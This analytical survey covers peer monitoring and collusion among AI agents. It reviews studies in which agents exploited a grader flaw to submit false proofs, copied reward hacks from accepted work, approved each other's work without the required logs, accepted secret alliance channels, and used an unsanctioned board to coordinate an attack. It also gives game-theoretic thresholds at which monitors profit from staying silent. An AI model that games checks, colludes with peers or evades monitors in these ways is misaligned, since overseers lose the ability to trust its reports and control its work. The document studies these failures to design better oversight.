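Small differences in these scores don't mean much. When Ye and Steinhardt reran the escalating rule with half as many repetitions, its score with fine-tuned marketing agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The evidence for their choice of penalty factor is also modest. A factor of 3 did best in six of the nine settings where they compared factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7, but worst in one. They attribute the wins of the larger factors to random variation, which could equally explain some of the wins for 3.

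Reputation was also meant to reduce the verifier's computing, because fewer reports from unreliable agents reach it. In 8 of the 12 settings, the escalating rule used less of the verifier's computing than checking every report. Across all settings, it used between 63% and 171% as much, averaging 99%, so the reason to use it is accuracy.

### Attacks that the simulations left out

Every population was half good and half bad, with each agent's character fixed from the start. Real agents might report honestly most of the time and lie only when a lot is at stake. An agent could build a reputation with accurate reports on minor offences and then use it to falsely accuse one important rival. The escalating rule limits how often this can happen, but the penalty for the first false report is fairly small. An agent with a ruined reputation might also return under a new name and start again at 0.67.

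Ye and Steinhardt assumed that nobody attacks the verifier itself. All four of the improved mechanisms rely on it to decide who is guilty, and it is a very small model that reads text written by both the accuser and the accused. A capable agent might learn to write reasons the verifier accepts, whether or not they are true. Reputation would then make matters worse, because every false report the verifier upheld would raise the liar's standing.

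The accusers also coordinated little beyond the occasional private message, and the mathematical analysis covers one agent at a time. The escalating penalty is much weaker against a group. A single agent that files ten false reports adds 165 to the denominator of its reputation, whereas ten agents that file one each add only 3 apiece. Each of the ten still has a reputation of 0.33, so any two can together trigger another check. They could still remove an innocent agent only if the verifier made a mistake, but they would get many more attempts.

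Voluntary reporting also misses any violation that nobody chooses to report. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen peer every few rounds, or paying a small bonus for reports that the verifier upholds. They also suggest considering the relationship between accuser and accused, because an accusation against a direct rival may deserve less trust. None of these measures would stop a reviewer from clearing a guilty peer that had bribed it.

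## Cheating and whistleblowing in groups of working agents

The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations reported one another because they were instructed to. In a Google DeepMind experiment, agents working on mathematics reported cheating without being asked. But nobody was reading their complaints, and in less than half an hour the cheating agents had taken every remaining problem.

Paglieri and colleagues describe the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they set out to study how agents collaborate and had not planned to test for cheating. They asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple problems to open conjectures. An automatic grader accepted or rejected each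 proof.

The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. They could also complain to the organisers through a feedback tool. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the grader would detect any attempt and give it zero credit.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the run began at 11:18 and that the group had genuinely solved 37 of the 71 problems by 12:15. An agent called prover-theta then found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs through. Over the next 27 minutes the group "solved" the other 34 problems, at nearly twice its earlier pace. The method spread largely through the library, where agents looking for good technique found the false proofs and learned from them. Some agents also shared the method in private messages.

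| Role | Agents | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite the ban |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs until the problems ran out |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 opposed it, but the other 14 were enough to complete the problem set.

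### Why some honest agents converted

Each problem locked permanently once the grader accepted a proof, so an agent could spend a long time on a genuine proof and lose the problem to another agent that submitted a false one with far less effort. The agents that switched to cheating noticed this, and some switched because they saw no way to compete honestly. "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" one wrote as the remaining problems were locked.

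They also stopped believing the warning. One convert reasoned that the threat "now appears to be a bluff", since its peers had submitted false proofs without penalty. The threat was fragile under the inspection game's compliance condition, p × s ≥ g. Zero credit takes away only what the false proof would have earned, so the sanction s is no larger than the gain g, and the condition holds only if the probability of detection p is 1. The instructions promised certain detection, but a single false proof in the library was enough to show that the promise was wrong.

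The converts fit Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, since they could see in the library that others were breaking the rule and going unpunished. But there were only five converts, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its behaviour. Experiments that change only what an agent sees provide better evidence, and several are described below.

### Complaints that nobody read

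One whistleblower, Prover-beta, lost a hard problem, looked up the winning proof in the library and discovered that it was false. It warned three peers privately, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and stopped work until the organisers restored order. Another, Prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test but did not exploit it. It posted a public warning, filed a report and left the simulation. Other agents, including a few of the converts, suggested repairs to the grader.

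*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle. The paper adopts a definition that requires disclosure to an outside body that could correct the wrong. The DeepMind agents had no such body, and the researchers read their complaints only after the run ended. Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the agents also could not remove a false proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. Their only sanction was to stop working, which left more problems for the cheats.

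One whistleblower, prover-phi, demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of their credit and reopen the problems. This restitution would have worked for the same reason as returning fish to the lake, because a false proof locks a problem without using it up. But the fishery's voting rule might have failed here, since a majority of the 100 agents is 51 and 62 of them didn't know that anything was wrong. A rule that let a few agents freeze a disputed proof until somebody had checked it would have suited a 27-minute episode better. The cheats could have used the same rule to freeze genuine proofs, so it would need protection against false reports.

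Paglieri and colleagues argue that fixing the grader is not enough, because exploiters are faster and more persistent than those who patch it. They treat the library as a commons and recommend Ostrom's remedies, namely graduated sanctions, a way to settle disputes, and rules that the participants help to make. I find this only partly convincing. The run is good evidence that agents will detect and report cheating unprompted, but no version of it let them impose sanctions, so we can only guess whether they would have used them well. Language-model agents in the public goods games often punished the wrong players or nobody at all. A sounder grader would also have prevented this episode.

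The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. But the timeline and the counts of each role come from a single run, with one model, one kind of task and a rule that gave everything to the first accepted proof. It is unknown how many agents would have converted without that rule. Prover-phi also suspected that the organisers were testing its alignment, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work.

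### How one accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on the same kind of spread, with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually with each entry labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

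The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. They come from experiments with different set-ups, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, plus a sentence on how code gets accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
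| An accepted cheat, plus a line that an audit had reversed it | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The 33% in the second row surprised me, because those agents had no example to copy. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, while agents with an empty team record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Agents seem to have given the written ban less weight than the grader's behaviour, much as the DeepMind converts did.

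A cheat in the record could influence an agent by showing a method that works and, if it is labeled as accepted, by suggesting that the method is allowed. Both effects seem to matter. When only the label differed, agents copied an accepted cheat far more often than a rejected one, which is evidence that permission has an effect. But most agents still copied the cheat when an automatic label marked it as rejected, which permission can't explain. An AI reviewer that read the code did better than the automatic label. Unlike agents that approve each other's work, it had no stake in the worker's success, and it let through only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat also cheated.

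Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next task. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Clearing an agent's context may therefore remove most of the influence, although it would also remove the memory of any sanction.

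Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from a single agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

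### When the spread grows and when it dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, offer a formula for the difference. Suppose each agent studies k accepted submissions before it writes its own. Let θ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of the k is a cheat, and u the chance that it gets an honest solution accepted when none is. If cheats make up a small share x of accepted work, the chance that an agent sees one is about k × x, so it submits a successful cheat with a chance of about k × θ × x. Honest work gets accepted with a chance of about u. The next share of cheats is therefore roughly x multiplied by

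R = k × θ / u.

Cheating grows from a small start if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.625 on easy problems, where honest work succeeds 80% of the time, so the share of cheats shrinks at each step. On hard problems, where honest work succeeds 20% of the time, R is 2.5, so a 1% share of cheats grows to 2.5% after one step and about 6% after two.

This may partly explain why cheating took off when it did in the DeepMind run. The group had already solved 37 problems, probably the easier ones, and fewer genuine proofs were arriving to dilute the false ones. Vaid's set-up is more extreme, because honest code could never pass the faulty test. Every accepted entry was a cheat, so the 94% figure is probably close to a worst case. In ordinary work, where honest agents usually succeed, a cheat would have to compete with more honest solutions.

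The formula treats k, θ and u as fixed, but they can change as the work passes from agent to agent. In some of Hu and colleagues' chains on hard tasks, agents added comments justifying the cheating code, and these justifications became more persuasive over time. Their estimate of R for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks was above 1 when the code included such comments, and cheating did grow along its chains.

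### Some models copy and others report

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. In all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

The ordering was different when Hu and colleagues tested older models. They first trained small open models until they cheated, then showed other models some of the resulting code from earlier tasks. With five examples, the share of new submissions that cheated was as follows, for two kinds of cheat:

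| Model | First kind | Second kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in DeepMind's swarm, is near the top, so a swarm running on another model might have cheated less. The low figures can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 almost never copied on its first attempt, but it cheated in up to about 30% of cases when that attempt failed and it could try again.

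Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, measured both whether agents refused to cheat and whether they reported a peer. They ran 420 teams of three agents on programming tasks with a faulty test, and added a scripted teammate that admitted to cheating, said it had reported the fault, or stayed silent. Agents cheated 62.9% of the time with a silent teammate, 66.2% after the admission and 55.7% after the honest message.

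These effects are small compared with Vaid's, probably because the teammate only described what it had done and didn't show any accepted code. There was also little room for an increase. Three of the seven models cheated in nearly every case or never, whatever the teammate wrote, and a fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, submitted its work without reading the message. The effect was much larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which usually tried an honest solution first. Its cheating rate rose from 78% to 98% after the admission and fell to 45% after the honest message.

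<br>

None of the 360 agents running on the two Claude models cheated, and 87% to 97% of their final reports mentioned the teammate's cheating. For each of the other five models, at most 20% of reports mentioned it. How well a company can rely on agents to report each other's cheating therefore depends heavily on which model it chooses. The agents that objected almost always told the user, not the teammate. Only two, both running on Claude Opus 5.5, urged the teammate to admit to cheating.

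### What a warning can do

In the DeepMind run, the warnings came after the system had accepted the false proofs, and Vaid found that this timing matters. When the record showed an unlabeled cheat, a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule against exploiting it cut cheating from 64% to 21%. With one cheat among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.

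When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after an honest peer gave the same warning, compared with 20% when there was no label. With the label, the peer was contradicting the system that decided what counted, and most agents followed the system.

Where the warning appeared also mattered. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect (78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, against 81 of 84 without the note). The note explained why that agent had given up on the task, so it may have been a less direct warning than the chat message. But when Vaid admitted in the record that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

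These results suggest letting honest agents suspend an acceptance rather than only comment on it. Vaid recommends this, and also recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see.

### Should agents be able to talk to each other?

Paglieri and colleagues argue for keeping agents connected, even though cheating can spread through shared work. Prover-beta discovered the false proofs in the same library that spread them, and warnings against the cheating method appeared on the board that could have spread it. Without these channels, prover-theta could still have cheated, but its peers would have had no way to notice.

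Paglieri and colleagues also think that agents would not stay isolated. The Indian Express quotes their claim that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents with no sanctioned channel used a message board of their own to coordinate a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Paglieri and colleagues would rather give agents a structured, auditable channel that is attractive to use.

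Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, suggests that agents would be unlikely to find a hidden message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. That would leave few readers with any reason to object. By contrast, anyone could have come across prover-rho's warning on DeepMind's public board.

Some evidence suggests that agents will use a monitored channel to raise problems. Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor would review the chat. The share of agents that discussed their tasks, which the instructions forbade, doubled from 3.2% to 6.3%, although the researchers had expected the notice to discourage this. Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and some were addressed to the team lead, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report to. But very few agents posted at all, and the notice did not reliably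 make them report the cheating teammate.

The case for open channels is incomplete because nobody has run the same swarm with and without them. The argument that agents build back channels when they have no official one rests on a few incidents, and they might still build them when they have an official channel that auditors read. Opening a channel also does more harm when agents tend to go along with their peers. Redwood Research suspects that training agents to work as subordinates of other agents may teach them more generally to comply with peers' requests and copy their behaviour, even when a peer is misbehaving.

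I think the choice between open and closed channels is too coarse. Chat and a library of accepted work are both open channels, but in Vaid's experiments a chat message from the cheating agent endorsing its own method had almost no effect (53 of 84 agents cheated, against 54 of 84), while an accepted entry in the record had a very large one. So a designer could leave the chat open and delay the library. If DeepMind's system had held each accepted proof for half an hour while a slower check ran, no false proof would have reached the library before the episode ended. Private messages would still have carried the method to some agents, but without the system's approval.

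### Sanctions that publicise the offence

Punishing in public can reassure those who comply, as it did the Valencian irrigators. The DeepMind converts needed this reassurance. If the organisers had quietly cancelled the false proofs after the run, the agents would still have seen cheats winning and concluded that the threat was a bluff.

But a notice about a cheat can also teach other agents how to cheat. In Vaid's audit experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the offender had been penalised. That was still about ten times the rate among agents that worked alone and were never shown the cheat.

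Fines for water theft in Valencia did not teach farmers how to steal, because every farmer already knew how to open a gate. The same is true of the five agents that share 100 processor-hours. If they read that one of them took 30 hours and lost 10 the next day, they learn no new method, since taking extra hours requires no special knowledge. Finding a flaw in a grader does require special knowledge, so a would-be cheat would gain more from the details of that offence than it would lose from the penalty.

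For offences of that kind, the notice should probably name the rule, the offender and the penalty, and the system should remove the offending work from the shared record. Auditors can keep a full copy where the agents can't read it. Whistleblowers need to take the same care. Prover-rho's public warning named the type of trick, so it could have helped an agent that wanted to use it. Nobody has yet tested whether removal works. Vaid left the cheat in view in the audit experiment, and lists removing rejected cheats from the record as a question for future research.

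Even a notice that leaves out how an agent cheated reveals that somebody did, and a long list of notices could suggest that everybody does. Ozer and colleagues found that, among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those whose teammate had admitted cheating described it as normal, often as the team's own norm, compared with 3.4% of those whose teammate stayed silent. The teammate's admission included the claim that "everyone does it", and no penalty followed. Notices could counter the impression that everybody cheats by also giving the number of checks that found nothing wrong.

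## Agreements between monitor and monitored

In DeepMind's swarm, the agents that objected to cheating had no way to penalise it. When a monitor's report does lead to a penalty, the monitored agent has a reason to offer the monitor something in return for not reporting it.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses how agreements between monitor and monitored affect an organisation. In one example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The employer can't tell which are faulty, so it hires an inspector to test a sample and report the faults. If the employer can observe every payment between the worker and the inspector, it can pay the inspector a fixed wage, which removes any reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay for each reported fault. But if the worker can secretly reward the inspector, both do better when the inspector leaves faults out of the report.

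Tirole finds that the inspector becomes "completely useless" if the employer never learns anything else about quality, and the employer would not hire one. The inspector has some value if the employer later observes a result that depends on quality, because the employer can then tie the inspector's pay to that result.

Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found in studies of a public accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly that foremen usually sided with their workers and that reliable information was hard to get from them. AI agents could, for example, reward one another with favourable reviews.

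### The price of silence

In the running example, a report takes s = 20 points from the violator and gives the monitor r = 5. If the monitor stays silent, the violator keeps 20 points and the monitor gives up 5, so the pair is better off by s − r = 15. Any side payment between 5 and 20 from the violator to the monitor leaves both with more than a report would. With a payment of 12.5, each gains 7.5.

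The deal is less attractive if somebody might uncover it. Let e be the chance of exposure and P the penalty that each agent then pays. The pair gains from silence as long as

s − r > 2 × e × P.

With a 10% chance of exposure, the right-hand side is 0.2 × P, so each agent must face a penalty above 75 points to remove the gain. That is almost four times the sanction for the original offence. At 0.4 points an hour, it is more than nine days of an agent's normal 20-hour allotment, and an agent with only a week left to run doesn't have that much to lose. With a 50% chance of exposure, a penalty above 15 points is enough.

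A larger reward for the monitor also reduces the pair's gain from colluding. If r rises to 15, the penalty only needs to exceed 25, and if r rises to 20, the pair has nothing left to share. In medieval Castellón, where the accuser kept a third of the fine, a thief and a witness could still have split the other two-thirds.

But a monitor that earns 20 points for a true report also earns 20 for a false one that the company believes. Suppose a monitor loses no points by filing a report, and the company upholds one false accusation in ten. Accusing an innocent peer then earns 2 points on average. The monitor could also extort points, since an innocent agent would give up to 2 points to avoid a 10% chance of losing 20. And if r rises above s, two agents can stage violations, report them, and share the difference.

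Bribery weakens deterrence without eliminating it. If the monitor checks a fifth of the time, a violator that pays 12.5 points when caught, instead of 20, expects to lose 2.5, so a violation worth 4 becomes profitable. However, the monitor now earns 12.5 from each violation it finds instead of 5, so it has reason to check more often. If it checks at least 32% of the time, the violation is no longer profitable.

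The two agents could also agree in advance that the monitor won't look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. In the running example, the agent could then violate in every round, gain 4 points each time, and pass 2 of them to the monitor, whereas both average zero in the equilibrium of the inspection game. This deal is worth only 4 points a round to the pair, so with the same 10% chance of exposure, a penalty above 20 points each would remove the gain. The paper shows that an employer can ignore such deals when checking costs little and is likely to produce information.

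Another way to break a collusive deal is to reward one side for exposing it. *Breaking the Secret* (2026), a paper on robots and other embodied agents that divide up tasks, proposes a reward large enough that at least one colluder gains by reporting its partners. Only the first valid report earns the reward, so it is clear who should receive it. An agent that expects 7.5 points from the deal would report it for any reward above 7.5, provided that it also escapes the penalty. The reward has to be less than the reported partner loses, or two agents could stage a conspiracy and split the proceeds.

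### Why the pair doesn't need a contract

No court will enforce a bribe, so each agent has to worry that the other will take the payment and report anyway. Repeated dealings between them can solve this problem. Tirole argued that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, which would help explain why organisations bring in outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

Suppose two agents swap roles every round, and whichever one is being checked takes the extra hours. The monitor could report its partner for 5 points, but that would end the arrangement, and both would go back to averaging zero. If it stays silent, it gains 4 in the next round, when it is its turn to violate, and another 4 every second round after that. Let δ (delta) be the chance that each round is followed by another. Silence is then worth

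4δ + 4δ³ + 4δ⁵ + … = 4δ / (1 − δ²),

which is more than 5 when δ is above 0.68. The monitor therefore keeps quiet if it expects a little over two further rounds on average. No payment changes hands, and neither agent has to trust the other's promise.

Raising r to 20 removed the gain from a single deal, but it doesn't prevent this one. It raises the threshold for δ to about 0.905, so a pair that expects ten more rounds together still does better by staying silent. The folk theorem in game theory is a general result of this kind. As *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) explains, almost any average payoff can be an equilibrium if the players meet repeatedly and are patient enough, although a particular agent may not be able to reason its way to that equilibrium.

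When a monitor and the agent it monitors share rewards, they can collude even without repeated interaction. If the company pays each member of a pair a 6-point bonus for a clean record, a monitor that reports its partner gains 5 points but loses the bonus, which leaves it 1 point worse off than if it had stayed silent.

Collusion is open when agents agree to it in messages, even if they hide the agreement in innocent-looking text. It is tacit when each agent responds to the other's behaviour without any message agreeing to collude. A monitor may also protect a peer that offers nothing in return, which requires neither kind of collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions that make collusion easy for people and firms to sustain: there are few parties, they meet repeatedly, they can observe one another, they have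 a lot to gain, they can detect and punish anyone who breaks the agreement, and outsiders monitor them poorly.

Mutual monitoring provides most of the conditions that support collusion by design. Two agents that audit each other every day are a small group that meets often, and each can read the other's logs. The company that set up the monitoring has therefore given them a way to check that they are both keeping to a collusive agreement, whereas a cartel of firms has to find its own way to check that members are keeping to the agreed price.

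### Pairs that learned to approve each other

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether language-model agents would drift into such an arrangement. According to *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which reused the simulation, two agents running on the same model work side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent completes its own task, such as analysing code or searching data, exchanges messages with its partner, and then accepts or rejects the partner's work.

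The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete work log. But the agents have five rounds of messages, each limited to 200 characters, and a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. An agent therefore never receives the complete log and can follow the rule only by rejecting.

Both agents earn 10 points whenever either one correctly judges whether the other's work is correct. In Luo and colleagues' own run, the work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting it earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earned 1.3. Two agents that accepted each other's work could each expect 17.4 points an episode, while two that followed the rule could each expect 2.6. After each episode, the agents learned whether their verdicts were right, and each wrote a private reflection that it carried into the next episode.

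Across ten models, pairs began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs. *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, adds that mutual approval became the norm in 79% of cases and occurred in 66% of all episodes. Mutual approval was absent at the start and became more common over time.

The models differed widely. Luo and colleagues calculated these figures from the published records of ten of the study's 50 task sequences, so each row covers only ten runs. The third column shows the number of runs in which mutual approval, once established, continued with at most one lapse.

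| Model | Episodes with mutual approval | Runs where it became the norm | Own tasks correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 90% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 90% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 90% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 60% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 60% | 84.0% |
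| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 70% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 10% | 86.0% |

The more often a partner is right, the more often a rule-follower learns that its rejection was wrong, so more accurate models should be more inclined to accept. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model, fits this pattern. Gemma 4 31B doesn't, because it approved far less than the average model despite being about as accurate.

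Rzeczpospolita describes three ways that pairs of agents reached mutual approval. In 90% of cases with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the agents openly agreed to accept each other's work because the full log would not fit. In 62.5% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent accepted first and its partner followed after seeing that this earned the reward. In 68% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, both agents independently decided that they should ignore the rule.

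Negotiation is open collusion, and following a partner's lead is tacit collusion. Parallel silence is harder to classify, because two agents may draw the same lesson from the same feedback without coordinating. But the feedback also told each agent whether its partner had judged it correctly, so the agents could partly observe each other's behaviour.

Private reflections seem to have led agents toward accepting without the log. In the study's records for Qwen3.6-27B, 98 of 100 agents wrote a reflection that loosened the rule before they first did so. After a reflection of this kind, an agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other reflections. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. An agent might write such a reflection because it has already decided to accept, so the timing alone doesn't establish that reflecting caused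 the change.

When the researchers changed the reward so that agents earned points simply for accepting, mutual approval by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero, Rzeczpospolita reports. An agent acting only to earn points would have accepted more readily. The newspaper interprets this to mean that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by the higher goal of judging the work correctly. If that is right, a direct reward for accepting might fail where a plausible reason to relax the rule succeeds, but the result covers only one model.

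### Was the rule to blame?

These agents were permitted only one verdict, and the feedback marked it wrong nearly nine times in ten. A human reviewer whose employer required documents that nobody could send would probably accept a summary too. On this view, the agents were working around a broken rule, and "collusion" is too strong a word.

The best evidence for this view comes from *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which used a version of the same game with only code-checking tasks. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs at the point where both agents had accepted each other's work twice, then resumed each history with one thing changed. In one version, the agents learned that they could now send complete logs, and one agent's work contained planted faults. Its partner accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The agents still cared about quality and checked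 properly once they could.

Still, the approvals they gave without logs were of little use, because the summaries did not help them tell good work from bad. Luo and colleagues' figures for the untrained Qwen3.6-27B imply that its agents accepted 21 of 26 wrong answers (81%) and about 71% of the correct ones. The reward was high almost entirely because most of the work was correct.

Making the rule possible to follow did not always restore checking, either. When Luo and colleagues allowed messages long enough for the log, the same model still accepted 18 of 26 wrong answers. In 35% of its verdicts, it accepted an answer without the complete log, even by a lenient test that ignored formatting differences. Cahyono's result may differ because of the models, the notice that logs could now be sent, or the faults themselves, since planted bugs could be easier to find than a model's natural mistakes.

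Adapting to an impossible rule also doesn't explain why the habit continued after the reward was gone. The table shows how often both agents accepted unverified work after each change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
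| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty rows matter most for the theory of side agreements. Accepting correct work earns 10 points more than rejecting it, so a penalty of 10 cancels that advantage even if the partner is always right. With that penalty in place, accepting never earned more than rejecting, yet most pairs kept accepting. The condition s − r > 2 × e × P assumes that agents add up gains and losses, but these agents mostly followed their own precedents. A company that set the penalty just above 75 might therefore change nothing, at least until the agents understood what the penalty was for. The audit message named the violation, and GPT-6-Luna responded to it strongly.

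Because Cahyono studied only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, these rates may overstate how persistent the behaviour is in general.

Replacing one of the two agents didn't stop the other from accepting unverified work. After the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the new agent never did. When the reward continued, mutual approval returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the new agent came from a different model. Rotating monitors between partners could therefore spread mutual approval if the monitors keep their memories, whereas Tirole's argument for short relationships assumes that a deal ends when the partners separate.

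Open and tacit collusion lasted equally well when the reward stopped, but they depended on different parts of the agents' memory. When Cahyono deleted the Gemini pairs' past chat messages, pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement still approved each other's work in 96% of episodes, while the rate for the others fell to 22%. Cahyono suggests that deleting the original agreement had so little effect because the agents had restated it elsewhere, for example in the reasons they gave for their verdicts. The comparison is tentative because the first group had only five pairs and the second had ten.

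Luo and colleagues show why it is hard to set the right penalty for wrong approvals. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong rejection. If its partners are right 87% of the time, an agent without the log does better by rejecting only if it would lose more than 12 points for accepting bad work. The necessary penalty grows without limit as partners become more accurate. They instead trained Qwen3.6-27B with rewards that depended on whether the log had arrived, rather than on whether a guess was right. Mutual approval fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, and the model solved its own tasks about as well as before. When paired with an untrained agent, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position, so the training did not depend on having a well-behaved partner. They tested this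 only in the game used for training, with some changes to its wording and message limits.

### Offers of a secret alliance

In the approval game, pressure from the feedback gradually led agents to collude. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied whether agents would choose to collude when openly offered the chance. They invited agents in four-player games to use either a private channel with one partner or a private strategic hint. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could decline without penalty, and the tool became active only if the chosen partner also agreed.

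Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the offer didn't mention unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the offer that mentioned unfairness and accepted the one that didn't. An explicit ethical warning cut acceptance among the larger models to 16% or less in all but a few conditions, but someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to include one.

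One of the games, Liar's Bar, has a simple form of peer monitoring. Players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and only the next player may challenge the claim. The agents that used the private channel challenged 97.6% of the time before it opened and 30.7% of the time afterwards, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. The channel did not require them to stop challenging each other, but about 74% of their messages contained a pact not to challenge. They also revealed their cards in about 80% of messages, so the pacts account for only part of the higher score. Zeng and Rudzicz ran these games with small open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models might have used the channel differently.

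An alliance failed if one partner refused. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hint but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused each invitation, and only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint alliances formed. An agent that knows its peers better could avoid choosing an unwilling partner if it is allowed to pick who checks its work. In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* (2025), agents preferred reviewers who shared their incentive.

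## Leniency towards peers without an agreement

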